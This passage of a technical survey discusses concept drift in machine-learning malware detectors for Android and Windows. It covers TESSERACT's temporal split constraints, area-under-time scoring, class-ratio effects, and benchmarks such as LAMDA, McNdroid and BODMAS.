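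Haque and colleagues call all such revisions label drift, but *Frouros* uses that term for a change in the class ratio, so "label revision" is less ambiguous. Revisions can also look like drift when a researcher collects every verdict on the same day, because vendors have had years to correct their labels for the oldest apps and perhaps only weeks for the newest.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the share of malware rises from 10% to 20% while the programs within each class stay the same. Its F1 rises from 0.81 to 0.85, but its accuracy falls from 0.962 to 0.944, so whether the drift hurt performance depends on the measure.

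In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

An attacker who knows DREBIN's weights can add harmless-looking strings with negative weights to an app until its score drops below the threshold. This changes the verdict on one app but barely changes the distribution, so it is not concept drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* similarly distinguishes natural drift, which comes from changes in the platform, benign apps and malware families, from perturbations, which test how sensitive a model is to constrained changes in features.

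That study also says that attackers who adapt their methods on a large scale cause "adversarial concept drift". The two positions are compatible if drift depends on whether the altered files circulate. Once thousands of them reach users, P(*x*∣malware) has changed, whatever the attackers' motive. A researcher who alters thousands of test files in a laboratory causes no drift, because users never receive them.

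### What a falling score leaves open

Some drops in recall are due to chance. In a month with 100 malicious test apps, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a drop to 0.75 the next month is little evidence of drift.

A fall that is too large for luck still need not come from P(*y*∣*x*). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into parts. Let R_old(*x*) be the classifier's average error on apps with features *x* under the old relation between features and labels, and R_new(*x*) the same under the new relation. The averages E run over the old apps, the new apps, or a shared set S of feature rows that are common in both periods:

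E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

- E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old] is large when the later period has more of the familiar apps that the classifier always found hard.
- E_S[R_new − R_old] is large when apps with the same features now have different labels. Only this part measures a change in P(*y*∣*x*).
- E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new] is large when the classifier does badly on apps that were rare or absent in training.

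A detector's recall can fall because a malware family it already tends to miss becomes more common. DREBIN, for example, tends to miss the trojan Gappusin. Suppose it catches 95% of other malware and 10% of Gappusin. If Gappusin grows from 1% of malware to 20%, recall falls from 0.94 to 0.78, even though Gappusin samples look the same as before and were always malicious.

The parts also call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing training data when familiar hard cases have become more common, and collecting new labelled examples when unfamiliar ones have. If the relation between features and labels has changed, the old data may be of little use, and the model may need different features.

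Drift and performance can be only loosely related. Alam and colleagues measured the distances between each month's apps and the training data in two Android malware datasets. The distances grew over time in both datasets and were larger in the one with DREBIN's features, but the fall in F1 tracked them more consistently in the other dataset. As a proxy for change in P(*y*∣*x*), they compared a neural network's internal representations of old and new apps, but these may also differ when only P(*x*) has changed.

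Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, did not know when their six Windows malware families had drifted, so they used a drop in accuracy and a shift in the data as separate signs of drift. They retrained decision trees every two months and measured how much the rules changed. One measure of rule change had a correlation with the next change in accuracy of 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu. They had few time windows, so neither figure is precise, but a measure whose correlation has opposite signs for two families is a poor guide to loss of accuracy.

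P(*y*∣*x*) is also hard to isolate on DREBIN because old and new labels can be compared only on feature rows that occur in both periods, and with hundreds of thousands of features an exact row seldom recurs. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones and treat those it cannot separate as shared. On Android apps, hostnames and newly introduced functions would probably reveal which period most examples come from, leaving few to compare. The method also works on a subset of the features, but the result then depends on the subset. For example, a new trojan with an unfamiliar server address is a change in P(*x*) if addresses are among the features. If the researcher drops them, the same trojan may have the same row as a harmless messaging app, in which case its arrival is a change in P(*y*∣*x*).

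## Why random and temporal splits give different scores

A detector usually scores higher on a random split of a corpus than on a temporal one. The usual explanation is that a random split puts samples from the same malware family in both the training and test sets, as it did with GoldDream.

### Known and new families

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families that occur in its training data and 40% of malware from families that do not. Its recall then depends on the family overlap *o*, the share of test malware whose families already occur in the training data:

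recall = 0.95 × *o* + 0.40 × (1 − *o*)

A random split pushes *o* close to 1. In ten-fold cross-validation, a test app from a family of *n* samples has no relative in the training data only if the other *n* − 1 samples all fell into the same tenth of the data. This is always true for a family with a single sample. For larger families, the chance is about 0.1 to the power *n* − 1, which is one in ten for a family of two, one in a hundred for a family of three, and practically zero for a family with hundreds of samples, like FakeInstaller.

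A temporal split gives a lower overlap, because some families first appear after the cut. Suppose half of the test malware belongs to such families. A researcher could also split by family, so that each family falls wholly into the training data or wholly into the test. With 1,000 malicious test apps, the three splits give:

| Split | Known families | New families | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
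| Random | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 95% |
| Temporal | 500 | 500 | 475 + 200 | 67.5% |
| By family | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The detector's ability on each kind of malware is the same in every row.

Pendlebury and colleagues argue that cross-validation inflates the scores of malware classifiers because it is likely to put at least one sample of every family into the training data, whereas a deployed detector has to classify samples from families that nobody had seen when training ended. One sample may not be enough to make a family "known", since Arp and colleagues needed about ten to recover much of DREBIN's detection rate. In practice, the change from 40% to 95% is therefore probably gradual.

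The example also holds the 95% fixed, but later variants of a known family may be harder to recognise than earlier ones. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests this on its own set of Android malware, which has family labels from experts' reports. It splits the data by year at 2020, 2021 and 2022 and keeps only test apps whose families also occur in the training data, so the overlap is 1. The models still did much worse than in random five-fold tests. For AndMFC, one of the two models, macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over families) was 42.6% at the 2020 split and 62.1% at the 2022 split.

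That is good evidence of change within families. However, the models had to name the family, which is harder than flagging an app as malicious, and the earlier splits left less training data. If recall on known families fell from 95% to 85% in the worked example, the temporal score would drop to 62.5%.

### Features that exist only in later data

Random and temporal splits can give different scores even if no new family appears, because existing families can start using new strings. Suppose Android gains a new function in 2016 and new versions of an old trojan call it. The weights of the trojan's other strings add up to 0.9, and the decision threshold is 1.0.

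A random split puts some apps from 2016 into the training data, so DREBIN can learn a weight for the new function, say 0.3. The trojan then scores 1.2 and DREBIN flags it. If the training data end in 2014, DREBIN has no weight for the function, so the trojan scores 0.9 and DREBIN doesn't flag it.

The same thing happens when mostly harmless apps adopt the function. A random split lets DREBIN learn a negative weight for it, which prevents some false alarms that a detector trained only on older apps would raise.

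New functions cause a different problem when the malware and goodware come from different years. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that a function can separate the two classes because the malicious apps in the corpus are older than the function, so a classifier that relies on it has learned to tell apps apart by age. A temporal split does not remove this shortcut if the goodware is newer than the malware in both the training and test sets.

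### The three constraints

Researchers raised the problem of time well before *TESSERACT*. *History Matters*, an early report on malware detection, asked whether a randomly sampled training set is equivalent to one that is historically coherent with the test set. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues credit earlier groups with the rule that training apps must be older than test apps, and add two rules of their own.

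- Training before testing. For every training app *s* and every test app *s*′, time(*s*) < time(*s*′).
- The same periods for both classes. The researcher divides the test period into slots, such as months, and within each slot takes goodware and malware from the same window of time.
- A realistic class ratio in testing. If δ is the share of malware in the test data and σ̂ the estimated share in the wild, then δ ≈ σ̂. For Android, Pendlebury and colleagues set σ̂ at 10%.

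The second rule also applies to training data. Breaking it there may make the classifier sensitive to irrelevant differences between the classes, but it does not bias the evaluation. The third rule covers only the test data, so a designer may choose any share of malware φ for training.

MaMaDroid's original evaluation satisfied only the first rule. It tested on later malware, but the goodware came from other periods and the best published score came from data that was mostly malware.

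Many papers cite these rules without applying all of them. McFadden, Kan and colleagues, in *Impact of “TESSERACT”*, counted 415 citations by September 2024. They found that 27 of the citing papers removed both temporal and class-ratio bias, 34 removed only temporal bias and 17 removed only class-ratio bias. Many of the other citations come from surveys and theses, which may have no classifier to evaluate, so the share of relevant experiments that follow the rules is higher than 27 in 415.

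The class ratio can be hard to get right even for someone who tries. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* orders its files by the week of first submission to VirusTotal and takes malicious and benign files from the same weeks, which satisfies the first two rules. However, its public test set is half malware, so the study adds a second analysis that removes some of the malware to reach a range of lower ratios, including one malicious file for every 55 benign ones.

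### The experiment on apps from 2014 to 2016

Pendlebury and colleagues sampled 129,728 apps from AndroZoo with dates from January 2014 to December 2016. Of these, 12,735 were malicious, and the share in any month stayed between 8% and 12%. They rebuilt DREBIN from its description, used the code that MaMaDroid's authors had released, and checked that both reproduced their published results. Then they varied how they chose the training and test apps. With 10% malware in both sets, the F1 scores were:

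| Setting | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on past apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The second row breaks the first rule because the classifier trains on apps newer than the ones it has to detect. Pendlebury and colleagues expected detecting the older apps to be easy, since a detector trained on one variant of an old family should recognise others. Both detectors scored higher than in the last row but well below their cross-validation scores. One possible reason for the shortfall is that some old families had died out before the training period, so training on newer apps did not help detect them.

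In the third row, the malicious test apps are newer than the malicious training apps, as the first rule requires, but the goodware and malware come from different time windows. MaMaDroid scored 0.65, twice its score in the last row. Someone who checked only the malware's dates would have accepted that result.

Most of the loss in the last row came from missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN raised 965 false alarms and missed 3,851 malicious apps, while MaMaDroid raised 274 and missed 5,689. MaMaDroid's monthly recall averaged about 0.20, though its precision averaged 0.77. We would expect this pattern if new malware lacks the strings that the classifier learned to associate with malware.

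Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) had reported a similar result in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*, using a smaller example with about 25,000 apps from 2015 for training and as many from 2016 for testing. Cross-validation overestimated F1 for two learning methods, but both methods' scores on goodware stayed high throughout the test year. Goodware scores are not very sensitive to missed malware here, because when nine apps in ten are harmless, a detector can miss half the malware and still be right about nearly all the apps it labels harmless.

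The class ratio can hide the effect of time almost completely. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 when trained on 2014 and tested on the later years. Flagging every app in such a test set as malware would give an F1 of 0.95, so both scores are very weak evidence that MaMaDroid can tell malware from benign apps. A researcher comparing the two splits at that ratio would have concluded that its performance hardly declined over time.

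### Area under time

A single F1 for two years of test apps does not show whether a detector failed at once or slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and summarise the results with a measure they call area under time, or AUT. Let *f* be a performance measure such as F1, *N* the number of test periods and *f*(*x*ₖ) the score in period *k*. Then

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ₊₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / 2, over *k* = 1, …, *N* − 1

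Area under time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, divided by the number of intervals between months so that the result lies between 0 and 1. If a detector's F1 in four successive months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. They add up to 2.15, and dividing by the 3 intervals gives an AUT of 0.717.

The plain average of the four scores is 0.70. AUT is slightly higher because it gives the first and last months half weight, and here the last month had by far the lowest score. Over 24 or 48 months the difference hardly matters.

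Each monthly score uses only that month's apps. A cumulative score pools all apps from the start of the test through that month. It gives a smoother line, but a bad month near the end barely moves it, so Pendlebury and colleagues prefer monthly scores. Their rule of thumb is at least 1,000 apps in each period. At 10% malware, that is only about 100 malicious apps, so monthly scores still vary a good deal by chance.

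AUT barely depends on the order of the scores. If the detector in the example had gone from 0.40 up to 0.90, its AUT would still be 0.717, the same as for a detector that scored 0.717 every month. A low AUT can therefore mean rapid decay or a detector that was poor from the beginning, and readers need the monthly curve to tell which. AUT also gives a month with few apps as much weight as a month with many. In one widely used corpus, December 2016 has only 75 samples. When Chow and colleagues left that month out, the AUT of one detector rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

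Pendlebury and colleagues used AUT to compare DREBIN, MaMaDroid and a neural network that takes DREBIN's features as input, later called DeepDrebin. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 score of the three in the original papers. In cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN and DeepDrebin scored about the same and MaMaDroid scored lower. When trained on data from 2014 and tested on the next 24 months, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. DREBIN did better than DeepDrebin for the first few months, so someone who could retrain often might still have preferred DREBIN.

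A change in ranking like this matters more for choosing a detector than the general fall in scores. If a random split inflated every score by the same amount, the best detector would still score highest.

### Tuning the share of malware in training

Raising φ, the share of malware in the training data, makes a classifier flag more apps, which raises recall and lowers precision. Pendlebury and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing φ without looking at the test set:

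1. Split the training period by date into an earlier part for training and a later part for validation, following all three rules. With 2014 as the training year, they used eight months and four months.
2. Train the classifier with φ = 10% and compute its AUT over the validation months.
3. Remove some goodware so that φ rises by a fixed step, such as five percentage points, then train and score again. When removing goodware, keep the apps closest to the decision boundary, because they affect it most.
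4. Repeat up to φ = 50% and keep the value with the highest AUT, rejecting any value whose error rate on the validation months exceeds a set limit.
5. Train on the whole training year with the chosen φ.

The type of error in step 4 and its limit depend on the goal. When maximising F1, they allowed at most 10% of all verdicts to be wrong. When maximising recall, they limited the false positive rate to 5%, and when maximising precision, they limited the share of missed malware to 15%.

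When optimizing F1, the procedure chose 25% for DREBIN and the neural network and 50% for MaMaDroid. The AUT over 24 months rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for DREBIN, from 0.64 to 0.65 for the neural network and from 0.32 to 0.53 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's missed malware fell from 5,689 apps to 2,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, so its total errors increased. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is, which F1 does not take into account.

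### What the extended version changed

The 2024 extended version of *TESSERACT*, with Kan and McFadden as first authors, moved the end of the test period from 2016 to 2018 and doubled the dataset to 259,230 apps. It dropped MaMaDroid, whose performance had levelled off, and focused on DREBIN and DeepDrebin. It also cut more than two million features to the 10,000 with the largest weights in a DREBIN model trained on the 2014 apps. This selection used no apps from the test years, so it avoids the snooping that feature selection often causes.

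DREBIN's F1 was now 0.85, 0.64, 0.30 and 0.47 in the four settings of the original experiment. The drop from cross-validation to the temporal split was slightly larger than before. Most surprisingly, taking goodware and malware from different periods now lowered DREBIN's score (0.30 against 0.47), although it had raised it in the earlier experiment (0.77 against 0.58).

A plausible explanation is that a classifier trained on mismatched classes learns partly to recognise the period an app comes from. This helps if the test apps have the same mismatch and hurts otherwise. Breaking the second rule therefore makes a score unreliable, but not always too high.

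The neural network's advantage did not last. Over all 48 months the AUT was 0.50 for DREBIN and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. The authors added an observation window to the measure, which lets a researcher compute AUT over shorter stretches, and the yearly values show where the earlier ranking came from:

| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
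| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin led only in 2016, the last year of the original experiment. The authors now say that deep learning is about as durable as the older method over the whole period. The differences are small, and Chow and colleagues have since found that AUT also depends on the training year, so the ranking has held up less well than the constraints used to produce it.

The new version of the tuning procedure allows φ to go almost to 100% and relies on the error limit alone for protection, which was not always enough. When the goal was recall, the procedure chose 95% malware for DREBIN, and the detector then raised false alarms on 48,891 harmless test apps over four years, about a quarter of the total. The search had limited the false positive rate to 5% on the validation months, but those four months came directly after the training apps, while some of the test apps were four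 years newer. The authors recommend repeating the tuning regularly.

They also tried the method on Windows programs and PDF files and found much less decay. Newer Android datasets cover later years, and the one from Haque and colleagues runs to 2025.

### From a gap to drift

In the experiment above, the difference between the cross-validation score and the temporal score may not measure drift alone, because the two evaluations also used different amounts of training data. Ten-fold cross-validation trained on nine tenths of the corpus, about 117,000 apps, while the temporal split trained only on the apps from 2014, about 58,000. In the extended version, the figures are about 233,000 and 58,000. Classifiers usually improve with more data, so some of the gap might have appeared even if apps had not changed.

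The two splits also test on different apps. Cross-validation tests on apps from every year, including 2014, while the temporal split tests only on apps from later years. If malware from 2016 was harder for any detector to recognise, even one trained on 2016 malware, the temporal score would be lower for that reason. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models on data that differ from their training data, gives a similar example from photographs of wheat fields. In some regions the wheat grows more densely and the heads are harder to count, so a model trained on other regions would do badly there, but a model trained on those same regions would also do somewhat badly.

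A size-matched random control removes both differences. For the 2014 to 2016 corpus it could work as follows:

1. Set aside a random half of the apps from 2015 and 2016 as the test set for both classifiers.
2. Train the first classifier on the 58,000 apps from 2014.
3. Train the second on 58,000 apps drawn at random from 2014 and from the other half of 2015 and 2016, with the same share of malware.
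4. Use the same settings for both, and repeat the random draws several times to see how much the scores vary.

The two classifiers now have the same amount of training data and are tested on the same apps, so they differ only in the age of their training data. Suppose cross-validation gives an F1 of 0.91, the size-matched classifier 0.86 and the temporal one 0.58. Then training volume and the choice of test apps account for 0.05 of the gap, and training on old apps accounts for the other 0.28, which is the time decay.

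*WILDS* calls this arrangement "mixed-to-test" and uses it wherever enough data exist. In its satellite image example, the training images are from before 2013 and the test images are from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst-performing region was 48.6% for a model trained on a mixture of both periods and 32.3% for one trained on the old images. The control is slightly conservative, because the mixed model has to fit both periods and may do worse than a model trained only on recent data. It also deliberately breaks the first of the three rules, so its score is useful as a diagnostic but doesn't estimate how well a detector would perform in use. Roth's shuffled version of walk-forward evaluation, which also matched training sizes, was a similar control.

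Pendlebury and colleagues did not run this control, but their results on updating the detectors provide some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, they added the 1% of new apps about which the classifier was least certain to the training data each month. This added 709 apps over two years, enlarging the training set by little more than 1%. DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.46. A general shortage of training data cannot easily explain such a gain from so few apps, so drift probably caused most of the original gap in scores. But part of the gain may come from how the apps were chosen, since uncertain cases are useful whatever their date.

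They also retrained on all the new apps every month, which follows the first rule because the classifier never trains on future apps. DREBIN's AUT reached 0.82, about 0.09 below its cross-validation score, and MaMaDroid's reached 0.68, about 0.15 below. Knowledge of future apps can explain at most roughly these remaining gaps, and differences in test apps and training volume may explain part of them. The rest of the original gaps came from not updating the detectors.

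The amount of training data can strongly affect scores when the time between training and testing is short. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) compared random and temporal splits on ten days of ad-click records. When the random split had 20% more training rows than the temporal one, its AUC on the first day after training was about 0.014 higher for all three models. A second run moved the training window one day later and kept the training sizes within about 1% of each other. The difference on the first day was then between −0.0009 and 0.0008, but on the third and fourth days the random split's AUC was again higher, by 0.009 to 0.019.

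The first-day gap disappeared in the second run, which suggests that data volume had caused part of it, though that run also used different days. The gap's return on later days is harder to explain by volume. Ad clicks are very different from malware, but the experiment illustrates that a test set only slightly later than the training data may show no decay even when much decay follows.

Measuring the features themselves is another way to check for drift. *SEROA* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, tested three existing models that identify the service behind a connection. All three had a macro-F1 above 90% on a random split, and about 75% on a split by time. For each service and each feature, the study then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between training and test data, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. It did this under both splits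 and took the difference:

Δ = *D*(time) − *D*(random)

The random split provides a baseline, because even two random halves of a dataset differ slightly by chance. The study found that the features had changed over time, which rules out less training data as the only cause of the gap. This does not show that the change caused the whole gap, because a classifier may ignore the features that changed most.

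*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* includes a simpler check that runs one random split of the same files through the same pipeline. Keeping the pipeline the same makes this a better comparison than one with another paper's cross-validation score. But a single random split doesn't show how much the score varies from one split to another, and unless the training sets are the same size, the comparison still confounds training-set size with time.

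Data can also change without producing a large gap between the two scores. A 90% class ratio hid nearly all of MaMaDroid's decay. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and a dataset collected at a single moment cannot show drift no matter how it is split.

### The case for random splits

Ten-fold cross-validation measures how well a classifier does on apps from the same mixture as its training data. In that setting, it is right for the same families to appear in both the training and test sets, because new apps would come from those families too. Pendlebury and colleagues call cross-validation useful for preventing overfitting and for estimating performance when there is no drift.

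Cross-validation also has practical uses. Before measuring decay, Pendlebury and colleagues checked their copy of DREBIN by running cross-validation on the original DREBIN data, and their F1 of about 0.94 matched the published performance. A poor score would have meant a faulty copy, whereas on a temporal split it could also have meant that the detector ages badly. Cross-validation tests every app once, which helps when malware is scarce, and it is often the only option for data without dates. Without the 0.91 from cross-validation, readers could not tell from a temporal score of 0.58 whether DREBIN had aged or had never been any good.

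Another defence of random splits is that companies update their detectors, so a temporal test of a classifier left unchanged for two years is also unrealistic. This has some merit, since monthly retraining raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82, closer to its cross-validation score of 0.91. But that retraining assumed correct labels for every new app each month, which Pendlebury and colleagues consider unrealistic. With only the most uncertain 1% of apps labelled, DREBIN's AUT was 0.71. Researchers who expect frequent updates to keep a detector accurate can simulate those updates in date order instead of using a random split.

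Pendlebury and colleagues point out that an analyst who uses a random split to see how a classifier would do without drift must still meet two of the three constraints, taking both classes from the same periods and using a realistic class ratio. The ratio explained most of the gap between MaMaDroid's published score and its cross-validation score, before the data were split by date.

Shuffling does not remove the bias that arises when malware and goodware come from different periods. Suppose all the goodware in a corpus is from 2016, all the malware is from 2014, and 40% of the goodware calls a function that Android introduced in 2015. None of the malware can call it. A random split puts this pattern in both the training and the test data, so the classifier learns to treat the function as a sign of a harmless app, and this raises its test score. It would then rate a 2016 trojan that calls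 the function as safer than it is. The score would be too high even as an estimate of performance without drift, because without drift malware and goodware would have access to the same functions.

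## How much drift malware corpora show

About ten years ago, researchers began training detectors on past files and testing them on later ones. Allix and colleagues did this with Android apps in 2015 and found that choosing known malware at random for training gave significantly biased results. Miller and colleagues did the same in 2016 with 1.1 million files that users had sent to VirusTotal over two and a half years. Newer classifiers still lose performance quickly. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* cites an Android classifier that Chen, Ding and Wagner trained on one year of apps, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

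Results like these cover a few years at most, so they cannot show whether decay continues at the same pace. Two newer benchmarks cover more than a decade of Android malware.

### Twelve years of Android apps

LAMDA, the benchmark by Haque and colleagues, contains 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, of which 369,906 are malicious. It has no apps from 2015 because AndroZoo lacked usable entries for that year. Haque and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, but held back the last month of each year as a baseline test. They tested the classifiers, without updating them, on apps from 2016 and 2017 and on apps from 2018 to 2025. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results over runs and years.

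The best classifier on the baseline was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three did about as badly. A linear support vector machine, the method behind DREBIN, fell from 0.950 to 0.529 and then 0.419.

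Nearly all the loss came from missed malware, while the false positive rate fell by half. Haque and colleagues think false alarms stayed rare because benign apps behave more consistently over time. But the false positive rate might also have fallen because the classifier was ageing, if newer apps of both classes contain fewer of the strings it learned to treat as suspicious.

The decay was uneven. The F1 of 0.595 for 2016 and 2017 has a standard deviation of 0.28, very large for a two-year average, which implies an F1 of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 in 2016 and 0.3 to 0.4 in 2017. Scores were higher in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, then fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. Collecting apps through 2017 instead of stopping in 2016 would have changed a researcher's finding from mild decay to a collapse.

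The size of the drop also depends on the corpus. LightGBM's performance fell much less on API Graph, an older Android corpus. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking discrepancies between two Android corpora from the same period.

### LAMDA and the three constraints

LAMDA follows the *TESSERACT* rule on matching periods reasonably well, because Haque and colleagues preserved the monthly distribution of both classes when sampling.

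In every test from 2016 onwards, the training apps are also older than the test apps, as the rules require. The baseline partly breaks this rule, because the classifier tested on apps from December 2013 had trained on apps from most of 2014. This probably raises the baseline a little and makes the later drop look slightly larger.

The class ratio is the biggest departure, since about 48% of the apps from 2013 and 2014 are malicious. To see how much this affects F1, we can apply LightGBM's average error rates to a test set with 10% malware, the share that Pendlebury and colleagues used:

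| Test apps | Reported F1 | F1 at 10% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 | 0.49 |

These figures are rough because an F1 computed from average error rates is not the same as an average of yearly F1 scores. They suggest that LAMDA's class ratio inflates the baseline by about 0.1 and that a corpus with a realistic ratio would have shown a drop of about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

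In the last years, the share of malware is too low instead. AndroZoo had few recent apps that four or more antivirus engines flagged, so LAMDA contains 7,892 malicious apps from 2023, 794 from 2024 and only 23 from 2025. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1.3% would raise about 580 false alarms on the 44,640 benign apps from 2025, so even if it caught all 23 malicious apps, its F1 would be about 0.07. The average for 2018 to 2025 gives 2025 the same weight as every other year. If the F1 for 2025 was zero, leaving that year out would raise the average from 0.47 to 0.54.

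Recall, which avoids this problem, fell from 98% to 36%. It is still unreliable for 2025, because detecting one more or one fewer malicious app would change it by over four percentage points. The near-balanced training data probably raised recall in every period, so a classifier trained on data with 10% malware might have missed even more malicious apps.

Haque and colleagues built their feature vocabulary from the training part of every year, including 2025, then dropped features with a variance below 0.001. For a feature that an app either has or lacks, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of apps that have it, so the filter removes strings found in fewer than about one in a thousand apps.

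This breaks the rule against using future data, but it helps the classifier only a little because strings that first appear after 2014 get no weight in training. The filter matters more. Apps from 2013 make up about 8.6% of the corpus, so a string found in 1% of them and never again would occur in about 0.09% of all apps, and the filter would drop it. The strings that survive tend to be ones that remained in use, which nobody could have identified in 2014. This probably lowers the baseline slightly and raises later scores, which makes the decay look milder.

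The number of features matters little for LightGBM, whose F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 was 0.50 with about 900 features and 0.47 with about 25,000. Doubtful labels do not explain the drop either. Haque and colleagues built ten versions of the corpus, each including only malware flagged by exactly N engines, with N ranging from four to thirteen. Scores fell steeply after the baseline in every version.

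### Other kinds of features

An app's behaviour might change more slowly than the strings that DREBIN reads from its file, and Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, built a benchmark that can test this. It has 858,859 Android apps from the same years as LAMDA, and three descriptions of each one:

- The static features are DREBIN's.
- The dynamic features record what the app did in a sandbox, such as the files it touched and the servers it contacted.
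- The graph features describe which functions in the app call which others.

Kamol and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 alone and took the static vocabulary only from that year's training data, which avoids LAMDA's problem with future features. The F1 scores for LightGBM were:

| Features | 2014 | 2016 and 2017 | 2018 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| Dynamic | 0.852 | 0.347 | 0.253 |
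| Graph | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Best combination | 0.926 | 0.397 | 0.479 |

No kind of feature prevented decay. With LightGBM, static features held up best, and they take the least work to extract. Combined features look better in the last period, but Kamol and colleagues report the best way of combining them for each classifier and test period. Choosing a combination by its test score is test snooping, so part of the gain from 0.357 to 0.479 is probably luck. The standard deviations are about 0.25, and in 2016 and 2017 the best combination did no better than static features alone.

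The sample also has survivorship bias. Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and kept only those for which all three kinds of extraction worked. This excludes apps that crash in a sandbox or resist disassembly, which may well be harder to classify.

They also measured how much each year's features had changed since 2013, separately for malware and benign apps. Benign apps had changed more, especially in their call graphs, which Kamol and colleagues attribute to changes in Android's functions, in frameworks and in how developers work. Although the classifiers in LAMDA mostly failed on malware, the two findings are compatible if most of the change in benign apps involves features to which the old classifier gives little weight.

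Some changes in benign apps do harm classifiers. Kamol and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of feature and compared their predictions. In 2024 and 2025, the dynamic classifier disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps. Over 98% of the apps from those years are benign, so most of these disagreements must involve a false alarm, either by the dynamic classifier or by the other two.

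### Windows files

Evidence about Windows malware is scarcer and covers shorter periods. BODMAS, a standard corpus for studying drift, contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs and records when each malicious program first appeared. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) divided about 91,000 of these files into 13 months, from September 2019 to September 2020. It trained a decision-tree classifier on the first month, used the second to set a decision threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and left the classifier unchanged for the remaining 11 months. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

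That is much milder than the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months that Chen, Ding and Wagner saw on Android. Class ratio does not explain the difference. More than half of the BODMAS files in this experiment are malicious, but there are so few false alarms that the final F1 would still be about 0.90 if only 10% were. The extended version of *TESSERACT* also reports milder drift on Windows.

The type of feature may be part of the reason. The Windows classifier uses the EMBER features, which include file sizes, byte counts, measures of randomness and imported functions. DREBIN relies on exact strings, so changing a server address removes a feature, while a small change to a Windows program may only slightly alter a byte count. *EMBER2024* (2025), a newer benchmark with more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files in six formats, uses an updated version of the EMBER features. *Drift-Aware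 Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* reports that EMBER2024's creators suggest these features are "resistant to concept drift due to small temporal changes".

However, the Windows and Android results cover very different lengths of time. McNdroid's static classifier still had an F1 of 0.916 on apps from the year after its training data, and collapsed later. The BODMAS classifier missed at most about 5% of malware in each of its first nine test months, then 10%, 15% and 17% in the last three. The data end there, so they don't show whether the decline would have continued.

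EMBER2024 also includes a set of malware that evades detection, which its creators describe as the first of its kind. A corpus without such files may understate decay, because antivirus engines are slowest to label the programs that are hardest for a detector to catch.

A more recent Windows collection, MB-24+, seems to change faster. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, gathered it from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, for March to December 2024, excluding June. Each month has 1,080 to 1,618 malicious files from 81 to 126 families, and 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared the month before.

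These percentages overstate how new the malware is because they count families rather than files, and a new family may have only one or two samples. A family absent in one month may also have appeared earlier. In BODMAS, families absent from the training month accounted for only 2% to 23% of each month's malicious files.

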